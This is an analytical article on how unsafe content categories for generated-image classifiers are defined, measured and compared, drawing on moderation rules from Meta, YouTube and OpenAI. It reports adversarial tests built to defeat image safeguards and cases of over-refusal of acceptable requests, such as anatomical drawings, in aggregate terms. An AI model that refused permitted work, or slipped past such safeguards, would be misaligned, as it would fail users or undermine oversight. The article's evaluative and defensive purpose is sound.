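# Defining and auditing unsafe content categories for classifiers that screen generated images

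## What image safety classifiers do and why "unsafe" has no agreed meaning

An image safety classifier is a model that labels an image safe or unsafe, or scores it for each of several kinds of restricted material. Each kind, such as hate, violence or sexual content, is called a content category. Services that generate pictures from written requests use these classifiers to block some pictures before anyone sees them. Human reviewers could check only a tiny fraction of the output. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's own count, people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools. A service's policy is its written rules for which images it blocks, allows or restricts.

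Companies, researchers and lawmakers do not agree on what an image safety classifier should look for. For example, a teacher may have good reason to want a medical illustration of a nude figure or a picture of a swastika for a history lesson, even though nudity and swastikas are what rules on sexual content and hate are meant to catch.

### From request to picture

Suppose a nursing student asks ChatGPT for an anatomical drawing of a nude figure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the checks such a request goes through. Before anything reaches the image generator, a language model compares the request with the policy, and the service refuses the request if it fails this check. A second model, the monitor, then examines the text and any images the student supplied. If nothing violates the policy, the generator makes the drawing. The monitor then examines the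 drawing, and the service shows or withholds it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index now also lists a card for version 2.6.

The image safety classifier performs that last check and, where users upload pictures, the one before generation. In OpenAI's system, the monitor does both. The company trained it to reason about the intent of a prompt as well as about policy, so the student's words can presumably affect how it classifies the drawing.

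Checking only the prompt would not be enough, because the same prompt can yield an acceptable picture from one model and a violating one from another. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) adds that the result can change even with the random seed, the number that fixes the generator's starting noise. Services may still rely heavily on the wording. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 5,940 pairs of an image and an editing instruction to four image editing systems. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT Image blocked 87.1% and 81.6% of the instructions with harmful wording. When the instruction was neutral (such as "improve the image quality") and the uploaded image was unsafe, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%. Yang and colleagues recorded whether a system returned a picture, not whether that picture did any harm, and they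 concede it is debatable whether refusing a neutral edit counts as success. The models they tested are also no longer their makers' newest.

OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke violations and ran them through its whole system. The share that the safeguards blocked varied widely by category. For one of its two new models, 10.4% of the sexual prompts ended in an acceptable image, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% produced a violating image that a user would have seen. For hate prompts, 87.7% ended in an acceptable image and the safeguards blocked 11.9%. These prompts are far harsher than ordinary requests, and OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors. The card also doesn't count acceptable requests that the system blocked by mistake, so it would not show whether the system wrongly withheld an anatomical drawing, for example.

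Image generators are not the only users of these classifiers. Online platforms run them on uploads, and often buy them in: for finding previously unknown child sexual abuse material, Tech Policy Press counted fewer than five commercial products. Dataset builders use them as well. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, a test of eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, recount how the data provider LAION applied two of them, Q16 and NSFW Detector, to report unsafe pictures in its collections. ("NSFW", not safe for work, is a loose label mostly for sexual images and sometimes for violent or shocking ones.)

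Researchers use classifiers to grade generators, sometimes after using the same classifier to clean the training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used the classifier LlavaGuard to label 7.94 million training images, and it flagged 96,000 (1.2%). They trained a generator on sets with more or fewer of the flagged images and used LlavaGuard to score the images it generated. This applies one classifier's definition of "unsafe" to both the training data and the output, so they also had three other classifiers score the results.

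### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many classifiers return more than a yes or no. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. To turn a score into a decision, the service picks a threshold and treats any image that scores above it as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable images.

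An invented example shows how to count the two kinds of mistake. A classifier screens 10,000 images, of which 100 violate the policy.

| | Classifier flags the image | Classifier passes the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image violates the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Image is acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of violating images that the classifier passes, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of violating images that it flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are violating, 80 of 278, or about 29%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.42.

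Precision and F1 depend strongly on prevalence, the share of all images that violate the policy. For the classifier in the table, seven in ten flags are wrong despite a false positive rate of only 2%, because acceptable images outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1. In the UnsafeBench dataset, about 40% of the images are unsafe. At that prevalence, the same classifier with the same two error rates would reach a precision of 96% and an F1 of 0.87. A classifier can therefore have a good F1 on a benchmark and still produce mostly wrong flags in a live service.

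Stricter safeguards let fewer violating images through but refuse more acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which accompanied an earlier image generator, reports both kinds of error, unlike the 2026 card. OpenAI tested the system on conversations that outside testers had designed to defeat the safeguards, first with prompt and output blocking alone, then with refusals by the chat model added. Adding these refusals cut violating outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals of acceptable requests from 5.9% to 14.4%.

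### No shared definition

The numbers in the table can only be calculated once someone has decided which 100 images violate the policy. For "unsafe images" in general, nobody has. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) says that the field had no rigorous definition and that what counts as unsafe depends on culture, and it proposes five categories of its own. A year later, UnsafeBench, by Qu and colleagues, again called the definition subjective, but adopted the 11 categories of OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E generator. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) makes the same admission and draws on the same policy. Researchers share a vocabulary largely because they borrowed OpenAI's rules, which the company rewrote in January 2024 to fit its separate services.

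The classifiers do not share a definition either. Q16 sorts images into morally positive and negative. According to *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), it does well on violence and disturbing content but fails to identify pornography accurately. The filter that comes with the open image generator Stable Diffusion leans toward sexual content, using 20 sensitive concepts that include "nude", "sex" and "porn". A developer could not learn this from CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, which describes the filter's use as identifying NSFW images and has "More information needed" in many other fields.

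Friedrich and colleagues measured the disagreement by running four classifiers on the same generated images, from the model with the cleanest training data. The share rated unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. Of the 7.85 million training images that LlavaGuard had passed, at least one of the other three classifiers flagged 14.7%, a majority of them flagged 1.0%, and all three flagged 0.1%. Some of this disagreement must be error, but the classifiers also differ in the categories they cover and in how strict they are, and greater accuracy would not remove those differences.

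Image services differ even more. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generators in May 2025, giving each the same 50 prompts twice. The prompts asked for pictures at odds with public health advice, such as a young person who looks fit as a result of vaping. ChatGPT produced no harmful images in 100 attempts, while Reve produced 98. Results also varied by topic within a service. Recraft made 19 harmful images in 20 attempts on tanning beds and none on teenagers who smoke. Ideogram made 20 in 20 on teenage smokers and only one on the theme of insulting overweight people. Chu and colleagues interpret such results as a lack of consistent standards, but the counts cannot distinguish a service that permits vaping pictures from one that forbids them and fails to catch them.

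Yang and colleagues found the same ambiguity. GPT Image carried out 70.4% of the edits they requested on unsafe political images, and Gemini carried out 34.8%. They found the companies' policies on political images comparatively thin, so this gap may reflect different rules. All the policies they surveyed prohibit sexual images, yet the commercial services' rates for those edits still ranged from 14.8% to 38.1%, which looks more like different enforcement of similar rules.

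Even a single company has reason to use more than one definition of "unsafe". OpenAI (2025) moves users it identifies as under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat an image's acceptability as dependent on the policy in force. They built a test on that idea, with policies for settings such as journalism, gaming, family products and particular regions. Their medical policy allows exposed nudity in a medical or educational context, while their strict family policy never allows it. Of their 265 test images, 262 are acceptable under one combination of policies and blocked under another.

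A developer may aim to exclude only what the law forbids, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Friedrich and colleagues point out that the resulting model can be safe under the developer's policy but unsafe under a broader list. They add that their own measurements are not evidence that any model's output is illegal.

### Harm, offence and broken rules

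Part of the confusion comes from using "unsafe" to mean that an image harms someone, that it offends a viewer, or that it breaks a stated rule.

Chu and colleagues assessed harm by having reviewers judge whether a picture conflicted with public health guidance. A picture of a cheerful teenager with a cigarette can do that without upsetting anyone who looks at it. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses offence as the test, adopting an older definition of NSFW as data that, on direct viewing, "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". A surgical photograph could qualify under that wording. OpenAI's system cards mostly assess whether rules were broken, by counting violations of the company's own policies.

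The answers to each question differ between the two pictures. The medical nude harms nobody if the figure is invented, but it will embarrass or offend some viewers. Whether it breaks a rule depends on the rule's wording. It should not break the rules of OpenAI's moderation model, whose sexual category covers content meant to arouse and excludes sex education and wellness. The swastika can distress a viewer even in a classroom, but the harm it does depends on who uses it and for what purpose. The same moderation model accepts only text in its hate category, so it does not check pictures of swastikas for hate in any setting.

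OpenAI tried to separate these questions when it launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour there, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that staff asked whether their discomfort with a request came from personal taste or from a prospect of real-world harm. Earlier, the model had refused requests such as making a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. Jang rejected a complete ban on swastikas because the symbol also appears in "genuinely educational or cultural contexts", and said the company was still working on ways to detect harmful misuse.

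A second person can check whether an image breaks a rule by comparing it with the rule's text. They can't check harm or offence this way, because harm depends on what happens afterwards and offence depends on who is looking. Both still matter to the person who writes the rule, since a classifier can accurately enforce a rule that serves no purpose. OpenAI reports that it has moved its evaluations away from matching images to a taxonomy (a full list of categories with their definitions) and towards the real risk of harmful output. This may bring the measurements closer to what people care about, but it also makes them harder for outsiders to reproduce, because judging likely outcomes requires more than the published category.

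### What changes when the image is generated

Social media companies were moderating pictures long before image generators existed, and some scholars think the companies' rules need little change. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, argue for a technology-neutral approach. Branda (2025), in *Generated Intelligence*, summarises this as applying existing rules consistently and focusing on the content's harm rather than its origin. This is persuasive for platforms that host pictures, but a service that generates them has different evidence available.

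A moderator who finds a swastika on a platform can read the caption, the replies and the account's other posts. A classifier that screens an image at generation has only the image and, at best, the prompt and the conversation around it. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) leaves hate and extremism out of its benchmark on the grounds that they are too hard to judge consistently without accompanying text. A prompt supplies only some of the missing context, because a user can ask for a poster for a history lesson and then share it elsewhere with a different message.

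A generated image may show a person who does not exist. The subject of a photograph has a real age and either consented or did not, even if a moderator cannot find out. An invented nude has only an apparent age, and there is nobody to ask for consent. Rules that protect the subjects of photographs therefore have to depend on appearance, or on resemblance to someone real, when they are applied to generated images. In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely online, and OpenAI's 2026 card lists more convincing deepfakes of real people as a new risk of its more realistic model.

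Finally, the service itself made the picture. A platform usually judges something that a user has already published, and it can take the picture down, label it, limit its reach or restore it on appeal. A generator's final check happens before anyone has seen the image, and it either shows the image or blocks it. If the check wrongly shows an image, the company has produced the violation, not merely hosted it. Users whose images are wrongly blocked have no picture to show an appeal reviewer. People inside the company can easily overlook these wrongful blocks too. Jang observes that people readily imagine how someone might abuse a permitted image but rarely count the good uses that a refusal prevents.

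## How moderation teams define hate speech and explicit imagery

A service that wants to allow some swastikas and nudes, such as those in teaching materials and anatomical drawings, needs a written rule to distinguish them from the ones it prohibits. Social media companies have been writing such rules since the 2000s, but for material that users had already posted, usually with text. An image service that borrows a rule therefore has to check which parts still work on a picture alone.

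### From cases to a written rule

Moderation teams tend to start drafting rules from examples. When YouTube considers a new rule, its policy staff watch dozens or even hundreds of videos to find out what each possible boundary would remove. They then offer colleagues several versions of the rule, with examples of videos each would remove or keep, and a choice of penalties such as removal or an age limit. Google's *Sharing our policy* describes a similar process at YouTube's parent company. Staff spot a concern, gather examples, look for what they have in common, draft the standard with enforcement guidance, and review the results after launch.

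Policy writers also have to name the harm, because different harms call for different penalties. Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* rule for Facebook and Instagram addresses two concerns. Some users are sensitive to nudity because of their age or culture, and some sexual images show people who are underage or did not agree to have the image published. A warning label can address the first problem but not the second.

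The policy writer then lists the elements that must be present before an image breaks the rule, and writes the exceptions. The Trust & Safety Professional Association notes that a documented exception is itself another rule, and its guide *Policy Development* shows how quickly a policy grows. A rule that says only "No nudity" leaves reviewers unsure whether body paint counts as clothing, whether a nude sculpture breaks the rule, and how they could know what the creator intended. Suppose the team bans visible female nipples to discourage sexualised images. The ban also catches photographs of breastfeeding. If the team exempts breastfeeding, the rule permits fetish images of adults or animals at the breast. If the next draft exempts only the breastfeeding of a human child, the team must explain how to judge a child's age and whether the child has to be latched on at that moment.

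TSPA calls the banned breastfeeding photographs false positives and the permitted fetish images false negatives, but these are faults in the rule, and a classifier's error rates would not reveal them. A classifier that flags a breastfeeding photograph under the first draft is applying the rule correctly, so mothers could keep losing their pictures even if its false positive rate were zero.

Companies usually write two versions of a policy. The public version is short and readable and seldom includes examples, least of all pictures. The enforcement guideline, which is often internal, gives reviewers detailed instructions for applying the policy, such as exactly how much of each body part an image may show. It may include decision trees. Reviewers may also use separate lists of slurs or banned groups, which the company can update without changing the policy.

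Companies have mostly kept these guidelines private, partly because people could use them to evade the rules and partly because they change often. Meta is an exception. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's published policy contained 26,298 words, of which 21,288 were enforcement detail. Bluesky, a smaller social network, had a policy of 3,014 words, but it does not publish its instructions to human reviewers, so the researchers had to use the rules of its commercial classifier instead. Even Meta does not publish everything. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, reports in its *Multiple Case Decision* that the company's internal definition of a "reference" to a dangerous organisation is broader than the public one.

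### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, and "don't drive too fast" is a standard. A standard such as "no gratuitous violence" can cover cases nobody foresaw, but it relies on reviewers having similar ideas of what is gratuitous.

Until about 2009, Facebook used something close to a standard, with reviewers relying on a single page of guidance and, to a large extent, their own discomfort. This worked while most reviewers and users were American students. As the company opened to a wider public and outsourced reviewing, Dave Willner drafted a rulebook of roughly 15,000 words. He reasoned that forty reviewers told to delete racist speech would disagree about what was racist, so he looked for criteria that anyone could observe. For example, he said that reviewers could consistently delete photographs of orange hats, but not photographs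 of ugly clothes.

Meta's current nudity rule relies on many specific visual details. It prohibits images of someone squeezing a woman's breast, and defines squeezing as a grabbing motion with curved fingers that leaves marks and clearly changes the breast's shape. Two reviewers would probably agree on whether a picture meets this test. But they might also agree that a picture with a flat hand was just as sexual, and still have to allow it under that clause. Facebook's early test for credible threats had the same weakness. A post had to specify three of time, place, method and target, so one that named only a victim and a weapon did not qualify.

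Moderation staff tend to put consistency first. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study with practitioners, reports that ambiguous policies are hard or even impossible to apply at scale. One interviewee said that unclear rules lead more people to break them. Another said that slow, uneven enforcement convinces scammers that the risk is worth taking. These are professional judgements, and the study did not measure how much more consistently reviewers apply a longer rule.

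Majumdar and colleagues measured the effect of adding detail to a policy, although they tested models that read the policy and then judge posts by it. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, many models given only short descriptions of each category flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. The annotators found violations in only 2.7% of the posts, so the F1 scores depend on about 27 violating posts. Even with the full policy, 45% to 69% of the four leading models' flags were wrong.

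The policy's detail did not settle every disagreement, and even a specific exception can leave room for argument about when it applies. The researchers asked two of the models to justify their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Each model left nearly half of the policy's 177 rules uncited, possibly because many did not apply to these posts. When one model classified a post as rude and the other classified it as safe, the first more often cited the definition of rudeness and the second more often cited the exceptions.

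Long guidelines are a burden on human reviewers, who have to learn and remember them. They are less of a problem for software. With the full policy, one of the models still processed about 49 posts a minute, down from about 61. An image service can therefore use longer rules than a team of reviewers can. But it probably also has to handle more unusual cases, because its users can request scenes that nobody has ever photographed.

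### The elements of hate speech

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions from research, official documents, social networks and two chatbots into 14 elements. Almost every definition includes a form of communication, a target and some problematic content. Melis and colleagues add the characteristic that motivates the attack, such as the target's religion, because without it the definition would cover any offensive language. Consequences, exceptions and implicit hate (irony, stereotypes or coded language) appear in only some definitions, but they decide many of the hard cases.

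Three sources combine the elements of a hate speech definition for different purposes. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* presents a working, non-legal definition to give UN bodies a common framework. Meta's *Hateful conduct* is a rule that reviewers enforce. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) offers five questions that a developer can use to build a definition for a particular task.

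| Element | United Nations | Meta | Khurana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | People attacked for religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or any "other identity factor" | People with a listed characteristic, such as race, disability, caste or sexual orientation; partial protection for migrants | Groups that the developer lists; the developer decides whether socially dominant groups count |
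| Kind of attack | An attack, or pejorative or discriminatory language | Listed attacks in two tiers of severity | Abuse linked to the group by a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur |
| Intent or effect | Not required | Not required for most listed attacks | Potential to incite violence or hatred; optionally discrimination or insult |
| Exceptions | None in the definition | Condemnation, reporting, self-reference, empowering use, satire | Optional, for example reclaimed use or artistic expression |

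Hate speech differs from other abuse in its link to a group. Khurana and colleagues give the example "They should lock you up!", which is threatening but is not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority. Adding a slur for that minority would make it hate speech. Meta and the UN also distinguish attacks on people from attacks on ideas, and the UN leaves out criticism of religious doctrines. The hashtag #BanIslam is hard to classify because it names a religion, yet Khurana and colleagues think it can clearly harm Muslims and contributes little to debate. Meta removes an attack on a concept only if the attack is likely to put that concept's followers at imminent risk of violence, intimidation or discrimination. To judge that, it considers outside circumstances such as an election or recent violence.

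Meta's list of attacks is the most detailed of the three and covers attacks in "written or visual form". The first tier includes comparisons with vermin or microbes, accusations of serious crime, slurs, and stereotypes historically linked to violence, such as Blackface. The second includes calls for exclusion, insults, and expressions of disgust. Meta protects refugees and other migrants only from first-tier attacks. Meta also exempts attacks on groups that the content describes as violent or sexual criminals, or that make up less than half of a larger group.

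Khurana and colleagues place more weight on what the words could lead to. Nobody has to prove an actual effect, but the developer must decide how serious a potential effect has to be, since "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence. The speaker can matter too. A joke about women comedians does more damage when it comes from an influential critic than from someone with few followers. None of the 20 English datasets in their overview takes the speaker into account, so a classifier trained on those labels is unlikely to learn the distinction.

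*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) builds a short, complete example definition from the five questions. The definition protects sexual minorities but not dominant groups, and it can be applied without considering who is speaking. To count as hate speech, a text must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur, and must either insult the group or incite violence, hatred or discrimination.

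Exceptions depend mainly on the speaker's purpose. Meta allows people to repeat slurs or someone else's hateful words to condemn or report on them, and to use such words about themselves or in an empowering way. The intention must be clear in all these cases, or Meta may remove the content. The exception for satire is narrower. The author must either mock the hateful part itself or attribute it to someone else in order to mock or criticise them.

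The three approaches can classify the same image differently. A hypothetical cartoon shows two men holding hands in straitjackets, under the words "Gay people are mentally ill". The UN definition covers it because it uses pejorative language about people's sexual orientation. Meta prohibits allegations of mental illness as insults against most protected groups, but since January 2025 its rule has expressly allowed them when they concern gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. The same cartoon about Catholics would break Meta's rule. Under the scheme of Khurana and colleagues, the developer chooses what counts as hate speech. If insults are enough, the cartoon qualifies. If only incitement to violence or hatred counts, someone must judge whether the cartoon could incite either.

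### The elements of adult nudity

Meta's nudity rule depends much less on what an image means. It lists body parts: visible genitals, visible anuses, close-ups of bare buttocks and, in most circumstances, female nipples. Covering genitals with a digital overlay does not make the image acceptable. The rule also lists sexual acts, from explicit intercourse to positions suggesting that contact is about to begin.

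The exceptions do not all lead to the same result:

- **Breastfeeding and protest:** Meta allows visible female nipples.
- **Medicine and health:** Meta allows genitals with a warning label, for example in images of childbirth or self-examination for cancer.
- **Famine, genocide and war crimes:** Meta allows nudity for adults only, with a label.
- **Art:** Meta allows nudity in "real-world art", such as a photograph of a painting or sculpture. If the nudity is the focus, only adults can see it, with a label.

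Whether an image is photorealistic matters for only some exceptions. In a medical context, Meta removes photorealistic images of explicit sexual activity but lets adults see non-photorealistic digital images of it, with a label. For ordinary nudity, Meta removes AI-generated images whether or not they look like photographs. Its exception for real-world art lets adults on Instagram see a museum visitor's photograph of a nude by Courbet, but Meta removes an AI-generated nude in Courbet's style. This rule may be sensible for a platform that does not want users to pass off pornography as painting, but an image service that copied it would have no art exception, because nothing it generates is real-world art. The service would have to decide whether to allow a generated nude in the style of an oil painting, and how to distinguish it from pornography in the same style.

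Even the list of body parts requires judgments that reviewers cannot always make from the picture alone. To apply the rule on female nipples, for example, a reviewer must decide whether the person is female. BetaNews' *Oversight Board recommends Meta change its policies* reports that the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of posts by a couple, one transgender and the other non-binary.

Meta removes sexual imagery by default, without requiring reviewers to determine whether the subjects consented, because reviewers often cannot tell. This includes images that their subjects were happy to publish. The default makes sense for photographs of real people, but a service would need another reason, such as viewers' sensitivities, to block a picture of an entirely invented adult.

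### Testing the elements on a picture without a caption

Khurana and colleagues limit their criteria to text and warn that images add complexity. The table below applies the main elements of both categories to a picture on its own.

| Element | What the picture may show | What it usually cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Target group | Religious dress, a flag, a stereotyped face | Whether the figure represents the whole group or one person |
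| Kind of attack | A comparison with an animal, a slur in visible lettering | Irony, or a coded meaning known only to some viewers |
| Intent or effect | A written call for violence | What the person sharing it wants, or how an audience will react |
| Condemnation or reporting | A crossed-out symbol, a newspaper page | A critical comment that accompanies the picture elsewhere |
| Reclaimed use | A self-description in visible lettering | Whether the user belongs to the group |
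| Nudity or sexual activity | The body part or act | The sex of the person, in some cases |
| Medical purpose | Anatomical labels, instruments, a clinic | Why the user wants the picture |
| Breastfeeding or protest | A baby at the breast, a placard | Whether a protest is real or staged |
| Real-world art | A frame, brushstrokes, a gallery wall | Whether the painting exists |
| Consent | Nothing reliable | Whether the subject agreed to the picture and to its publication |

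The first row is difficult because a drawing of a violent criminal in religious dress may attack everyone of that religion or show only one criminal. Meta's exemption for groups described as criminals depends on which it does. In a post, the caption often makes this clear, but without a caption the reviewer has to guess.

Some of Meta's exceptions explicitly require reviewers to check the surrounding text. Under Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* rule, a third party can share certain material about a non-consensual act to condemn it or raise awareness, "to be determined by context/caption". If an image service copied this exception, its classifier would need evidence that the picture does not contain. The prompt is only a partial substitute for a caption, since anyone can claim an educational purpose in it.

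Moderation rules need a default for posts whose context is missing. Under its *Dangerous organisations and individuals* rule, Meta may remove references to its top tier of hateful and violent groups if they are unclear or lack context, including those without a caption. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* explains that such references can include symbols and incidental depictions, though Meta allows them if the user is clearly condemning, reporting on or neutrally discussing the group. For bullying, Facebook once relied on the target's complaint. Its reviewers couldn't see the history between two users, so if a private individual reported that a post was about them and they disliked it, the company generally removed it. An image generator has no such complaint to rely on when it checks a new picture.

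This test works reasonably well for the anatomical drawing. Its nudity is visible, but so are signs of a medical purpose, such as labels, a neutral pose and a cross-section of an organ. A service could allow genitals in drawings with such features as long as no sexual activity is visible. The rule would still get some cases wrong. It might block an unlabelled figure that a nursing student wants for practice in naming the parts, or allow a pornographic drawing to which a user has added a few labels. The service mainly has to decide which visible features are good enough evidence of a medical use.

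The swastika is much harder to classify. A classifier can detect the symbol, but a bare swastika shows no target group as the hate speech definitions use the term, and the picture does not show whether its user wants to teach or to intimidate. Meta's rule on dangerous organisations fits better, since its examples of prohibited glorification include a sentence defending Hitler. But that example is text, and a newly generated picture has no caption yet. An image service that removed every unclear reference could block a teacher's picture along with a neo-Nazi's.

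The service could instead allow swastikas unless the picture itself attacks or celebrates someone. The teacher would then get an illustration, but a user who plans to add a hateful caption later would get the same one. Blocking swastikas in front of cheering crowds would tighten the rule, but it would also block a realistic picture of a 1930s Nazi rally, which the teacher might well want.

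## The category lists used for generated images

The best-known category lists for generated images are far less detailed than Meta's rules. Each category has a name and about a line of definition, with no exceptions for history lessons or medicine. Many of these lists are based on one OpenAI policy from 2022, and the categories changed as researchers copied, shortened and reworded them.

### Where the lists came from

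OpenAI wrote that policy for DALL·E 2, its image generator at the time. It told users not to make images that "are not G-rated or that could cause harm", G being the American film rating for films suitable for children. Mozilla Foundation's *Computer says no* quotes this line and asks what harm means here, who suffers it and who decides. The policy then listed 11 categories, which Qu and colleagues adopted for UnsafeBench:

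| Category | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| Hate | Hateful symbols, negative stereotypes, comparing groups to animals or objects |
| Harassment | Mocking, threatening or bullying an individual |
| Violence | Violent acts; the suffering or humiliation of others |
| Self-harm | Suicide, cutting, eating disorders and similar |
| Sexual | Nudity, sexual acts or services, anything else meant to arouse |
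| Shocking | Bodily fluids, obscene gestures, other subjects that may shock or disgust |
| Illegal activity | Drug use, theft, vandalism and other crimes |
| Deception | Major conspiracies; major ongoing geopolitical events |
| Political | Politicians, ballot boxes, protests, campaign material |
| Public and personal health | Treating, preventing, diagnosing or transmitting disease; people who are ill |
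| Spam | Unsolicited bulk content |

Read literally, these definitions prohibit a picture of a nurse giving a vaccination. Such broad definitions suited OpenAI's cautious introduction of a new product, which began with a limited number of trusted users and added more as the company gained confidence in its safety systems. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company also rejected attempts to depict celebrities and prominent politicians.

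*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) drew on this policy for I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that test whether a generator produces inappropriate images. I2P's seven categories are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, the first seven on OpenAI's list in the same order. The paper includes only "tangible acts" of inappropriate behaviour, which would explain why deception, politics, health and spam are missing. It keeps "shocking", although the word describes a viewer's reaction rather than an act.

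Schramowski and colleagues searched Lexica, a gallery of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 keywords and collected the prompts behind up to 250 images per keyword. A prompt's category therefore reflects the search that found it, not a person's judgment of the picture. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports significant inconsistencies in I2P's labels and replaces them with new ones. Even so, I2P's seven categories became common in research. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* uses them, but its classifier shortens "self-harm" to "wound", which also describes injuries from accidents and surgery.

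Qu, Shen and colleagues derived the categories in *Unsafe Diffusion* from generated images. They ran Stable Diffusion without its safety filter on 4,047 prompts from Lexica and 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist material. The classifier Q16 flagged 4,840 of the 12,141 resulting images. An algorithm sorted the flagged images into 16 clusters by similarity, and two of the researchers described the ten most typical images in each cluster. They identified five unsafe themes: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. Five of the 16 clusters showed nothing evidently unsafe, and most of the harmless images contained illegible text.

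The five themes are less independent of OpenAI's list than the method suggests. The researchers had found the Lexica prompts by searching for 34 keywords from the DALL·E policy, and their final descriptions drew on both that policy and the documentation of Hive, a commercial moderation tool. They used Q16 to select the images for clustering, so any content it missed could not become a category. The themes do not include self-harm, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

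Developers of classifiers and benchmarks have compiled lists of very different lengths. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, compare where the lists came from and how far a user can change them:

| List | Categories | Origin | What a user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 6 | Google's responsible AI toolkit | The prompt and the threshold |
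| LlavaGuard | 9 | A list written for images | Exempt a category or adjust its rules, but not add one |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 14 | Meta's list of hazards in text | Exempt a category; larger changes need retraining |
| AIR-Bench | 314 | Real-world policies, combined | Select from the 314 |

A longer list does not necessarily cover more, since one broad category for violence can include everything that another list divides into ten categories. The divisions matter when a service wants to allow some violent images but not others, such as battle paintings but not torture. With a single category, the service has to write that distinction itself.

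OpenAI has moved from listing subjects towards listing uses. Its *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October, includes a list headed "Protect people" that covers harassment and defamation, the promotion of suicide or disordered eating, sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, terrorism, weapons and illicit activities. The list mentions hate only as a motive for violence and does not mention ordinary nudity.

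OpenAI's rule on public figures changed in a similar way. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* allowed GPT-4o's image generator to depict public figures unless they opted out through a form, but still barred users from making pictures to harass, impersonate or defraud anyone. A benchmark built on the 11 categories therefore tests rules that OpenAI no longer applies in that form.

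### Six hard images under five lists

The next table applies five lists to the same six pictures. The first two are the DALL·E policy and the themes of *Unsafe Diffusion*. The third is the seven research categories, in the more detailed wording of two later works, *ART* (2024), which expands each category into keywords, and *Keep It CALM* (2026), which turns each into a question for an automated judge. The fourth, from a design service's help page titled *Content Policy*, names 12 categories of images the service may block but does not define them. The fifth is OpenAI's "Protect people" list. The table's entries are interpretations of the lists' wording, and the services might decide differently.

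| Image | DALL·E policy | *Unsafe Diffusion* | Seven research categories | *Content Policy* | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical drawing of a nude figure | Sexual | Sexually explicit | Sexual | Porn or Health | None |
| Swastika on a history poster | Hate | Hateful | Hate | Hate | None, unless it promotes violence |
| Cartoon of two men holding hands in straitjackets, captioned "Gay people are mentally ill" | Hate | Hateful | Hate | Hate or Toxic | Possibly harassment |
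| Open wound during surgery | Shocking or Health | Disturbing or Violent | Shocking | Health | None |
| Real politician in handcuffs after an invented arrest | Political | Political | Illegal activity | Politics | Possibly defamation |
| Healthy-looking teenager vaping | Possibly Health | None | Possibly Illegal activity | Possibly Health | Possibly illicit goods |

The four older or simpler lists largely agree on the drawing and the swastika, but only because they make no exception for the purposes that make those pictures acceptable. "Nudity" covers the nursing student's drawing, and "hateful symbols" covers the teacher's poster. OpenAI's newer wording can allow both pictures, but someone then has to judge what a picture promotes, which is much harder than recognizing a symbol.

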